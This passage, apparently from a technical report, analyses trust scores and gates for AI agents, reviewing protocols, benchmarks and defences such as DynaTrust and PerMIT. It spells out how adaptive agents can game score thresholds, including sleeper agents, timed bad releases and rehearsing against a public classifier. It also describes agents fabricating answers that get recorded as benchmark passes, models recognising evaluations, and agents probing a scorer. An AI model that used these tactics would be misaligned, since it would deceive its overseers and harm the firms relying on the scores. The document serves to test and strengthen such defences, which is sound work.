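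Some components count only when their signal is present, such as a model's rank on a public leaderboard, which has a weight of 1. A poor rank worth 20 points would lower the sample score from 87.4 to 75.1. If the owner keeps the model off the leaderboard, the score stays at 87.4. Both scores are correct under the rule, so recomputing the score doesn't help a company notice a missing signal.

### Signing a number that nobody can recompute

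*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. AGTP is a proposed network protocol for agents, and this companion document covers how agents carry trust scores between 0 and 1. Each score has a timestamp and a signature from the provider that issued it. The formula stays secret because Hood regards it as the provider's intellectual property.

The scheme is modeled on credit bureaus. Companies such as Experian and Equifax collect payment records from many lenders, compute a score with their own formula and sell it to whoever is deciding on a loan. Hood invites them to do the same for agents, in competition with new providers. One provider might give the release agent 0.9 and another 0.6, both with valid signatures. The invoicing company could confirm who issued each score and when, but not which provider had judged the agent more accurately. Providers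 may include a breakdown of the score but don't have to.

A signature still stops the agent's owner from inventing a score or editing one before it reaches the buyer, and it prevents a provider from later denying what it issued. The timestamp lets the buyer reject a score from before the agent's last update.

AGTP sorts agents into tiers, separately from the score, by how strong the proof of their identity is. An agent reaches the top tier if its owner proves control of an internet domain, enters the agent in a public log, or combines the domain check with proof of control over a blockchain address. An agent without such proof can belong to the second tier and still have a high score.

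The draft's rules for reporting these tiers seem to let an operator misreport an agent's tier. An agent's registration record states its tier, and its identity document may state one too. If the two disagree, the server must use the identity document, because the draft gives priority to what the operator declared. An operator could apparently write "tier 1" in the identity document of an agent registered in tier 2, and the server would repeat it in every reply. Another part of the draft explains how a buyer can check the key behind the registration record, but it also lets buyers base decisions on the server's replies alone.

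Hood's document is version 02 of an Internet-Draft, dated June 2026 and due to expire on 30 December 2026. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops the internet's technical standards. Publication doesn't imply IETF endorsement, and under the standard notice on every draft, readers should cite it only as "work in progress". Hood, who works for the company Nomotic, submitted this one independently and aims for "Informational" status, which wouldn't make it a standard. He calls it an early working draft, with placeholders for the list of dimensions and the method of computing scores. HCS-25 is also a draft, and HOL wrote it outside the IETF.

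### Logs that reveal changes

A signature protects one entry, but someone could still remove the bad entries from an agent's record without being noticed. A hash-chained log makes this harder. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different hash. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. Updating entry 41 to match creates the same problem in entry 42, and so on to the end of the log.

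Whoever runs the log can recompute all those hashes in a fraction of a second, so the chain protects against tampering by its operator only if an outsider keeps a copy of a recent hash. If the invoicing company stores the latest hash every evening, the agent's vendor can't rewrite entries more than a day old without the company noticing.

Public transparency logs, which AGTP uses to register agents, arrange the hashes in a tree instead. A reader can check about 20 hashes to confirm that a log of a million entries contains a particular one. Readers also need to compare the logs they see, because a dishonest operator could show different logs to different people.

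None of this detects an event that was never logged. If the vendor's software doesn't record the six bad releases, the chain over the other fourteen is intact, and the Beta score is 15/16, or 0.94. To catch this, the company needs a second record of how many releases took place.

### Passes that don't deserve the name

Authentic evidence can still be false if the witness lied, made a mistake or never looked. A test reviewer can sign the statement "all tests passed" without running any tests. The signature identifies the reviewer, so the company can discount that reviewer's later reports, but only once it discovers that the tests weren't run. In the ERC-8004 registry, one of HCS-25's inputs, hardly any ratings come with evidence that the reviewer dealt with the agent.

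Even a record that an automatic grader produced may not mean what it seems to mean. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, examined runs that a benchmark had recorded as passes. They used 108 tasks from *Agents' Last Exam*, a collection of long professional assignments that scripts grade automatically, and five agent configurations. Each pass had to clear four checks:

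1. Running the grader again on the saved output gives the same verdict.
2. The answer came from work the agent did, which the researchers test by searching for its values in the output of commands the agent ran and in the material it read.
3. The agent made no seriously false claim about what it had achieved.
4. Five repeated runs all end in the same band: pass, partial or fail.

Only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, a second benchmark, 76 of 180 did. When the researchers reran the original grader, it gave some recorded passes a score of zero. Every model had passes with no traceable computation behind the answer, although some had ten times as many as others. Fixed rules alone rejected most of the passes that failed. Where a language model had to judge the evidence, its judgement counted only if at least two of three votes agreed.

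The check for where an answer came from searches the agent's command outputs and everything the agent read. Suppose a task asks for the average invoice in a large file, and the agent types "$412" into its report without opening the file. The check can flag the number as made up because it appears in none of this material. If the agent instead puts the invented number into a small program and runs it, the check may not catch this, because the number then appears in a command's output. Sediqin and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

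The remaining 77% of passes weren't all undeserved. The researchers also rejected a pass if they couldn't run its grader again offline, or if the agent didn't repeat its result. An agent that passes a task 90% of the time passes five times in a row only 59% of the time, so it would fail the repetition check 41% of the time without having done anything wrong. Instability was the main reason for rejection on Terminal-Bench. For a trust score that estimates reliability, a lucky pass is still a true observation, and enough observations will show how often the agent fails. But passes with invented answers make the score less accurate as they accumulate.

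Grading errors can also lower an agent's score. A grader may give zero because a file has the wrong format, even though the values in it are right. Sediqin and colleagues therefore separate the checks that protect the result and those that concern only its packaging, and can recommend upgrading a run that failed only on packaging. They leave the recorded score unchanged and report their findings beside it.

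The method needs a saved record of the agent's steps, a grader that others can run, and a reference answer. A company trying to predict whether a release will upset its customers has none of these. It has to wait for complaints and accept that some of its evidence will remain wrong.

### Checking work without trusting the worker

A company that can't watch an agent or a scoring service at work can use three techniques to check what happened there.

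| Technique | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Re-execution: run the same program on the same inputs | The inputs produce the stated result | Whether the inputs are true |
| Hardware attestation: a processor signs a fingerprint of the code it has loaded | A particular program ran on a genuine machine | Whether the program is right, and whether its inputs are true |
| Zero-knowledge proof: mathematical evidence that hidden data satisfy a stated condition | The condition holds for that data | Whether the data are true, and whether it was a sensible condition |

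Re-execution works well for a formula like HCS-25's, which always gives the same result for the same inputs, but less well for a language model, which may give a different answer each time. The person checking also needs to see all the inputs, which may include customers' private data.

Hardware attestation avoids both problems, since nobody has to repeat the computation or reveal the data. But it requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, and attackers have broken such chips before. It also would not have caught the error in the deployment service that counted finished installations as good releases, because that service ran exactly the code its owner intended.

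A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a manufacturer. Suppose the agent's vendor keeps a private log and has given the company its hash. The vendor could prove, without revealing any entries, that the log with this hash produces a score of at least 0.75. The proof would be valid even if the log omitted six failures.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) proposes such proofs for individual requests. An agent would prove that its request satisfies a policy in the current circumstances without revealing private details. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, supported by an existing prototype, and separates the proof from evidence of the agent's identity and later actions. For example, an agent could prove that it is allowed to release version 12 but then release version 13.

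### Three properties of a gate

The remaining claim concerns the software that acts on the score. Programmers can test it by trying cases, but they may not think of the case that fails. A model checker is a program that takes a simplified description of a system, works through every state the system can reach, and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. If it finds one, it reports the steps that lead there. For a system with a gate, the rules could be:

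1. **Threshold:** whenever the controller carries out action *a* for an agent, score ≥ threshold(*a*) at that moment.
2. **Revocation:** whenever score < *r*, the agent loses all its permissions within *k* steps.
3. **Recovery:** after a revocation, the agent can't write anything until an operator approves.

Even a simple gate can break the threshold rule. Suppose the release agent requests permission with a score of 0.76, the gate approves, and the request waits in a queue. A report of a failure in an earlier release then lowers the score to 0.70. A minute later, the controller carries out the request. To catch this, a tester would have to produce the failure between approval and execution, whereas a model checker tries every order of events.

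The checker can test only what the description covers. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) describes a protocol for trust decisions that others can recompute, and it points out that a verdict of "deny" blocks an action only when some party refuses to carry it out. That party could be the invoicing company's own gateway. The threshold rule could then fail at the gateway, so a checker with a description of only the scoring service could not test whether the rule holds.

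### A state machine for telephone networks

*Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, by Sharma, Uttam and Kumar of Ericsson (2026), describes a system well suited to model checking. Mobile networks combine equipment and software from several vendors. One vendor's agent may use another vendor's tool, for example to adjust antennas, and keep using it after the tool's maker has noticed that it no longer works properly. The paper proposes a shared format in which each vendor publishes how much its tools can be trusted.

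Every tool has a score, which is 100 minus weighted penalties for things like drifting from approved settings or touching equipment outside its permitted area. It also has a state, which determines what it may do:

| State | What the tool may do | How it gets there by default |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Possibly write, under close observation | Every new tool starts here |
| Trusted | Everything | At least 7 days of learning with few anomalies |
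| Monitored | Everything, under closer observation | Score below 70 after an anomaly |
| Restricted | Read only | Score below 50 after at least 24 hours as Monitored, with repeated anomalies or a policy breach |
| Revoked | Nothing | Score below 20 after at least 4 hours as Restricted, with continued violations or an operator's decision |

A sixth state is for tools that an operator has permanently removed. Sharma and colleagues prove that a tool can move between states only along the listed routes, so it can't go directly from Trusted to Revoked. The proof doesn't cover the conditions attached to each route, including the scores, so it doesn't show that the machine responds to a low score. They leave model checking to future work.

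Working through the three rules by hand already shows that the threshold rule fails if writing is supposed to require a score of 50. In the researchers' example, a tool whose score drops from 80 to 20 at once moves only to Monitored, where it keeps its write access for at least 24 hours. At the two calls a minute assumed in their simulation, that is 2,880 calls. Agents from other vendors receive a notice when the state changes and can stop using the tool, but the state itself does not force them to.

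The revocation rule fails as well. The proof gives a minimum of three transitions and 28 hours between Trusted and Revoked, but no maximum. A tool with a score of zero can stay Monitored for as long as nobody reports repeated anomalies or a policy breach. Sharma and colleagues chose the delay to give operators time to step in before a brief disturbance shuts down a useful tool. That may be right for a fault, but it gives an attacker at least a day. An operator can skip the waiting times by changing the policy.

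The recovery rule holds. A Revoked tool needs an operator's approval to become Restricted, and it can't write until it moves up again to Monitored.

A model checker would probably also find a mistake in the paper. When an operator changes the thresholds, an algorithm updates every tool's state. Sharma and colleagues claim to prove that every state then matches its score, with Trusted reserved for scores of 80 or more. But the algorithm demotes a Trusted tool only if its score is below 70, so a Trusted tool with a score of 75 stays Trusted, although their definition makes it Monitored. The gap between 70 and 80 makes sense as a way to stop tools from switching back and forth, but it contradicts the claim that every state matches its score.

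A computer can run such a check on one tool almost instantly, because six states, 101 possible scores and 25 values for the hours spent waiting make only 15,150 combinations. With 30 tools that affect one another, as in the researchers' simulation, the number of combinations has more than 120 digits. Engineers therefore check a few tools at a time or use a less detailed description, and have to argue separately that the result holds for the full system.

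The state machine also can't check whether the reports it receives are true. Sharma and colleagues note that vendors have an incentive to exaggerate the faults of competitors' tools and play down their own. Their method for tracing past damage depends on a complete log of each tool's actions, and they guarantee this only if nobody is trying to deceive the system.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves out

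Unlike a model checker, a proof assistant can cover systems with unlimited numbers of states. People write the proof, and the program checks every step. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a proof assistant called Lean 4 for a system that protects agents' memory. An agent that reads a malicious web page may store hidden instructions and follow them weeks later. PerMIT isolates everything from outside sources until a person, such as the user, or a language model confirms the exact text at a gate.

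Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems. The first guarantees that every value passed to a sensitive tool, such as a payment service, was either typed by the user or confirmed by the user, character by character, for that tool. The second guarantees that the agent behaves the same in any two runs with the same user input, random choices and on-screen displays, whatever the locked-away text contains. An attacker can therefore influence the agent only through what the gate shows. In tests with Trojan Hippo, a benchmark that plants dormant instructions in an agent's memory, no attack succeeded when the agent or a small model did the confirming.

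These theorems don't guarantee that trusted information is true. In the PerMIT paper, trust "denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness." If the user confirms a fraudster's account number because it looks like the supplier's, PerMIT will pass it to the payment service, and the theorem will still hold. The proofs also assume that the system labels every piece of text with its true source, that nobody can change stored text, and that the screen shows what is really there.

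A confirmation may also last longer than a user expects. It is tied to one value and one tool, but not to a task, purpose or time. Once the user has confirmed an account number for paying one invoice, the agent can use it for another payment months later without asking again, provided the user has also typed or confirmed the other details.

The Lean proofs cover only a single user. PerMIT also has a shared memory, in which an entry becomes available to everyone without further checks once a minimum number of users have confirmed it. The number of confirmations gates access much like a trust score. For this part, Jiang and colleagues rely on ordinary written proofs and simulations. They prove a limit on how often a poisoned entry gets through, but it depends on how many identities the attacker can ever obtain, which Lean can't check.

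## How to test a score against agents that adapt to it

An agent may find a way around a score even if the score is calculated correctly from true evidence. Testing for this means letting an agent try, but in many published tests the dishonest agents follow a fixed pattern, whatever happens to their scores.

Suppose the invoicing company lets its release agent act alone when its Beta score is at least 0.9. Below that, an engineer reviews each release and catches every bad one. The company always learns how one release turned out before the next. The company tests the rule with an agent that ships a bad version half the time, at random. That agent has almost no chance of reaching 0.9 unless its first eight releases are all good, which happens about once in 256 runs, so the rule looks excellent in this test.

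An agent that knows the rule makes eight good releases, which bring its score to exactly 0.9, and then ships a bad one. Its score drops to 0.82. Nine more good releases bring the score back to 0.9, and the agent ships another bad one. Over 100 releases, the engineer reviews all ninety good versions, while the ten bad ones pass the gate without review.

### Cheaters in a simulated market

By 2005, researchers had published many trust models but had no common way to compare them. *A specification of the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed*, by Fullam, Klos and colleagues, proposed a shared simulation that could also host competitions. Its agents appraise paintings and buy opinions from one another. The 2006 competition had 17 entries. A competition shows which agent does best against the other entrants, but it doesn't measure how much a determined cheater could take from the users of a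 particular trust model.

Kerr and Cohen built a separate simulation to measure that in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (2009). ART didn't suit them because its agents both buy and sell, and every transaction has the same price, so an agent can't be honest in small sales and cheat in large ones. In a companion paper the same year, they proposed a general testbed based on their market.

The market has 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers are always honest, a third cheat at random half the time, and a third follow the strategy under test. Buyers pay first and discover after 14 days whether they were cheated. Filling an order costs 75% of its price, so an honest seller keeps $25 of a $100 sale, while a cheater who ships nothing keeps all $100. A seller who always cheats therefore needs only a quarter of an honest seller's sales to earn as much.

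Kerr and Cohen tested the Beta system, TRAVOS and three other designs against four cheating strategies. In Tran and Cohen's system, buyers learn only from their own purchases. Yu and Singh's system separates doubt from distrust and uses referrals from neighbours. In Basic Trunits, sellers must put up units of trust for each sale and lose them if they cheat. Three of the strategies were familiar. In reputation lag, sellers were honest for 45 days, cheated for 15 and then opened new accounts. In re-entry, a form of whitewashing, they cheated on every sale. In value imbalance, they cheated only on large sales. The new strategy was proliferation, in which a seller delivers honestly but offers the same goods through many accounts.

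The table shows the average attacker's profit as a percentage of an honest seller's. The last column is for attackers who simultaneously used all the strategies except proliferation, through separate accounts.

| System | Random cheating | Proliferation | Reputation lag | Re-entry | Value imbalance | Three at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 332% | 139% | 5,573% | 146% | 6,765% |
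| Beta system | 63% | 307% | 59% | 229% | 126% | 288% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 318% | 74% | 310% | 225% | 613% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 492% | 270% | 263% | 200% | 723% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 521% | 101% | 292% | 35% | 578% |

Four of the five systems made honesty more profitable than cheating at random. But under every system, at least three of the four strategies earned more than honesty. The attackers in the last column didn't need to know which system they faced, because accounts whose strategy failed sold little.

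These results came from conditions that favoured the trust systems. Buyers always told the truth about sellers and shared their reports with everyone. The attackers also didn't strictly adapt, since they followed schedules whose parameters Kerr and Cohen had picked without tuning. An attacker who adjusted the schedule to its own score could do better, so the Beta system's 59% against reputation lag doesn't prove that the system is safe.

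TRAVOS did worse than the simpler Beta system against value imbalance. Once a TRAVOS buyer has enough experience with a seller, it stops asking others, so it misses their warnings when the seller starts to cheat.

Most of the strategies depend on free new accounts. If an engineer at the invoicing company has to register every agent, value imbalance is the only strategy left. It worked against four of the five systems. Basic Trunits resisted it because the trust at stake grew with the size of the sale.

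### The least that ratings can reveal

Testing attacks one by one can't rule out a worse one that nobody has tried. For dishonest ratings, *Using Information Theory to Improve the Robustness of Trust Systems* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2015) instead calculates how much a user can still learn when the dishonest raters choose the strategy that reveals the least. It measures this in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

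*Quantifying Robustness of Trust Systems against Collusive Unfair Rating Attacks* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a small case. Four reviewers each have a yes-or-no opinion, so there are 16 possible combinations, or 4 bits to learn. The controller knows that two reviewers are colluding, but not which two. The other two always tell the truth.

If the colluders always report the opposite of what they think, the ratings leave six possible combinations, one for each pair that could be lying, and so supply 4 − log₂ 6 = 1.4 bits. The strongest strategy leaves eleven equally likely combinations and supplies only 0.5 bits. Under this strategy, both colluders lie six times in eleven, exactly one lies four times in eleven, and both tell the truth once in eleven. Constant lying is a weaker attack because predictable lies still give the controller some information.

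Wang and colleagues then measured the attacks that researchers had used to test published trust models. One test, of the model FIRE+, used ten honest raters and either twenty who praised everyone or twenty who always lied. Praise left the user with 5.8 bits of information. The paper reports 22.52 bits for constant lying, but that figure comes from a base-10 logarithm. The paper's own formula gives 5.2 bits, so lying was slightly more harmful than praise, contrary to the paper's ranking. Both attacks were far weaker than the strongest attack by twenty colluders, which would have left 0.03 bits.

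The earlier of the two papers also considers raters who report how many of their n dealings with an agent went well. It finds that dishonest raters can make these reports useless only if the honest share of raters is 1/(n + 1) or less. With ten dealings each, that is one rater in eleven, so the reports can contain some information even when most raters are dishonest.

To extract that information, the user has to know how many raters are honest and what the others do. TRAVOS and two other models became overconfident when raters used the strongest strategies. A method that assumed those strategies gave more accurate estimates, as expected when its assumption was exactly right. It was also more accurate against other strategies, and when it had to rely on TRAVOS's estimate of how many raters were honest.

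Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016) found in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?* that the most harmful raters tell the truth less than half the time, even in their first rating. The obvious way to imitate an adaptive rater is to have it tell the truth for a while and then start lying, which is far from the most harmful pattern. If users can tell afterwards which ratings were true, a rater that starts lying late hides no more information than one that lies from the beginning.

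These measures suit ratings, where the harm is that somebody learns less. They don't measure financial loss, which matters most when a score gates an action.

### DynaTrust and its sleeper agents

A sleeper agent behaves well until a trigger, such as a particular kind of request, makes it turn malicious. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, propose a defence for teams of language-model agents. Every agent starts with a trust score of 1, and the system audits each instruction that one agent sends another:

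1. A small language model classifies the instruction as benign, ambiguous or harmful. Benign ones go through.
2. For the rest, the system picks a jury of trusted agents with relevant expertise. Each juror estimates the risk from 0 to 1 and states its confidence. An estimate above 0.85 counts as a vote to block.
3. The system weights each vote by the juror's trust score times its confidence, and passes or blocks the instruction.
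4. The result updates the sender's trust score.
5. If that score falls below 0.3, the system cuts the agent off and replaces it with a copy that has the same role but an empty memory.

The score is α/(α + β), as in the Beta system. A safe instruction adds ω to α, and an unsafe one adds ω × Ψ to β. The factor ω is larger for critical tasks. The penalty Ψ is much larger than 1, so an agent loses trust much faster than it gains it.

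How quickly DynaTrust cuts off an agent that starts attacking depends on the length of the agent's record, because old evidence keeps its full weight. Suppose ω = 1, Ψ = 10, and the agent starts with α = 1 and β = 0. After 20 safe instructions, one attack lowers its score to 0.68, and the fifth lowers it below the cutoff of 0.3. After 100 safe instructions, the first attack lowers the score only to 0.91, and the system cuts the agent off after the 24th. If the auditors catch an agent attacking in 15% of its instructions, its score settles at 0.36, so it stays connected indefinitely.

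The auditors block the attacks they catch, so most of the harm comes from those they miss. The system records a missed attack as a safe instruction, which raises the attacker's score.

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on teams of agents that write software, using four multi-agent frameworks and five language models. They mixed five ordinary programming tasks with each malicious one, in random order. The first four rows of the next table are averages over the 20 combinations of framework and model, excluding the roughly 7% of attacks that the models refused on their own.

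| Version | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First check only | 7% | 1% |
| Jury only | 41% | 15% |
| Everything except changing trust scores | 80% | 7% |
| Full DynaTrust | 92% | 2% |
| Isolation after a single failed check | 95% | 15% |

The trust scores therefore add about 12 percentage points and reduce false alarms. Isolating agents after one failed check blocks slightly more attacks, but the teams complete only 66.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 84.9% under DynaTrust and 85.4% with no defence. AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each message without regard to history, blocked 48.7% of attacks. The paper's summary gives the improvement over AgentShield as 41.7%, but the averages differ by 43.7 points. It also describes the results as "exceeding 86%", but the lowest is 85.4%.

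In a longer run of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the malicious agent's score dropped after each attack and partly recovered in between. DynaTrust did not cut the agent off until turn 69. Its replacement quickly reached a score of about 0.95, and the system blocked another attack at turn 89.

Li and colleagues describe a sophisticated adversary that builds up trust before it attacks, but the one they tested attacked whenever a preset trigger appeared, even when its score was close to 0.3. Like Kerr and Cohen's random cheaters, it didn't plan around its score.

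An adversary that knew the rule could also rehearse against the model that performs the first check, then send only instructions that model classifies as benign. In the tests, it was a compressed version of Mistral-7B, which anyone can download. Replacing the agent may not remove the problem. If the malicious behaviour comes from the underlying model rather than the agent's memory, the copy will have it too but start with a clean record, so DynaTrust itself would have whitewashed the agent.

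### Whether the other adversaries adapted

Most of the other defences were tested against adversaries that were no more flexible. In the tests of credibility scores, warm-up weights, Trust-Gated Capability Control and TRAVOS, the attackers had instructions or scripts that did not depend on their scores. Sarker and colleagues' saboteur could choose its own objections, but its goal was to wreck the talks, not to keep a good score. AgentValve's tests varied only the number of fake identities, although its theorem also covers other strategies.

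### A test for the release agent

The company could run a better test in a copy of its system with invented customers and invoices. It first has to decide what its adversary knows, what it can spend and what it stands to gain:

| Part of the adversary | Setting for the test |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | The formula, the threshold and its own current score |
| Budget | One identity, 100 releases per campaign and 50 practice campaigns |
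| Payoff | $2,000 for every bad version that reaches customers, minus $50 for making each release, good or bad |

A language model can play this adversary if it has the rule, its goal and notes from its earlier attempts. Kerr and Cohen's strategies would give it a starting point. After the practice campaigns, the testers run its most profitable plan in new campaigns. They can repeat the test with an adversary that doesn't know the rule, to see how much protection comes from keeping it secret.

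Lei and colleagues' simulated market has two features worth copying. It can delay ratings for a set number of rounds, to simulate flaws that take weeks to surface. It can also send sellers messages about financial trouble, to test whether an honest agent starts to cheat under pressure.

Earlier calculations for the invoicing company assumed that a good release earns $1,000, a bad one costs $9,000 and a review costs $100. With those figures, the adversary that ships one bad version in ten produces these results:

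| Measure | How to calculate it | Result with a gate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Compare scores with the success rate of releases that passed the gate | The score was 0.9 each time, and none went well |
| Damage before revocation | Add up the losses before the agent loses its permission | $9,000 each time, and $90,000 in total because the gate reopens |
| Adversary's profit | Subtract its costs from its income | $15,000 |
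| Cost of crossing the threshold | Find the least it must spend to pass the gate | $400 the first time and $450 after each bad release |
| Honest agents wrongly blocked | Count the reliable agents that fail the gate | For agents with a reliability of 0.95, 26% after 20 releases and 3% after 100 |

Across all 100 releases, 90% went well, which matches the threshold. The company would see the problem only if it looked separately at the releases nobody reviewed.

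The company also needs to know whether it does better with the score than without one. The next table shows its result over 100 releases, with an honest agent that never fails and with an adversary that stays away if it can't profit.

| Control | Honest agent | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No scores, every release allowed | $100,000 | −$900,000 |
| Gate at 0.9 | $99,200 | −$9,000 |
| Gate at 0.989 | $91,200 | $0 |
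| Fixed permission, every release reviewed | $90,000 | $0 |

The threshold of 0.989, which followed from the price of a review, requires 89 good releases for each bad one. To cheat once, the adversary must therefore make 90 releases at $50 each, which costs $4,500, more than the $2,000 it would gain. In general, if a release costs the adversary c and a bad one earns it g, cheating is unprofitable when the threshold is above 1 − c/g, which is 0.975 here. If a bad release earned the adversary $10,000, the threshold would have to be above 0.995.

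But the safer gate saves the company only $1,200 compared with reviewing every release, because the engineer has to check the first 88 and the savings of $100 per release start only after that. The calculation also leaves out anything the adversary earns from good releases. If the company pays for them, as it would pay any vendor, building a good record no longer costs the adversary money.

### How many trials are enough?

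Suppose the company wants to show that the adversary gets a bad version past the company's controls in fewer than 1% of campaigns. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance that the controls hold in all n independent campaigns would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. So if the controls hold in all 299 campaigns, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Campaigns needed with no failures | Campaigns needed with one failure |
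|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

One trial here means a whole campaign, because an adaptive agent's releases depend on one another: it uses the good ones to prepare for the bad one. If each campaign has 100 releases, the company needs 29,900 releases to rule out a rate of 1%. That is feasible in a simulation but would take centuries at one real release a week.

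The campaigns must also be independent, which is hard when the same model plays the adversary every time. With a correlation of only 0.01 between campaigns, 299 of them provide about as much information as 75 independent ones, and the company can rule out only rates above roughly 4%. If the company changes the rule after a failure, it has to start counting again.

Even 299 clean campaigns limit the estimated success rate only for the adversary tested. A cleverer adversary, or the same one with more practice, may succeed more often.

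### When the agent recognises the test

The calculation also requires the agent to behave the same way in tests as in real use, and language models can often tell the two apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, and people would do so 92% of the time. Both found tests easier to spot in transcripts of agents at work, which is the kind of material trust scores usually rely on.

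A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but one with something to hide could. Agents in a security evaluation also tried to learn how its scorer worked, according to an August 2026 report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

The company can make its tests harder to recognise by using real requests with the customers' details replaced. It can also compare how an agent behaves in obvious tests and disguised ones. If the agent breaks more rules in the disguised tests, its results in the obvious ones poorly predict what it will do at work.

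The engineer could also test the agent during its real work by reviewing a random share of the releases that pass the gate, without telling the agent which ones. If the engineer reviews 10% of them, the adversary with ten bad versions has a 35% chance of getting all ten through. At 30%, the chance is about 3%. Random reviews are less effective against an agent that plans a single bad release, which would escape a 10% review nine times in ten.
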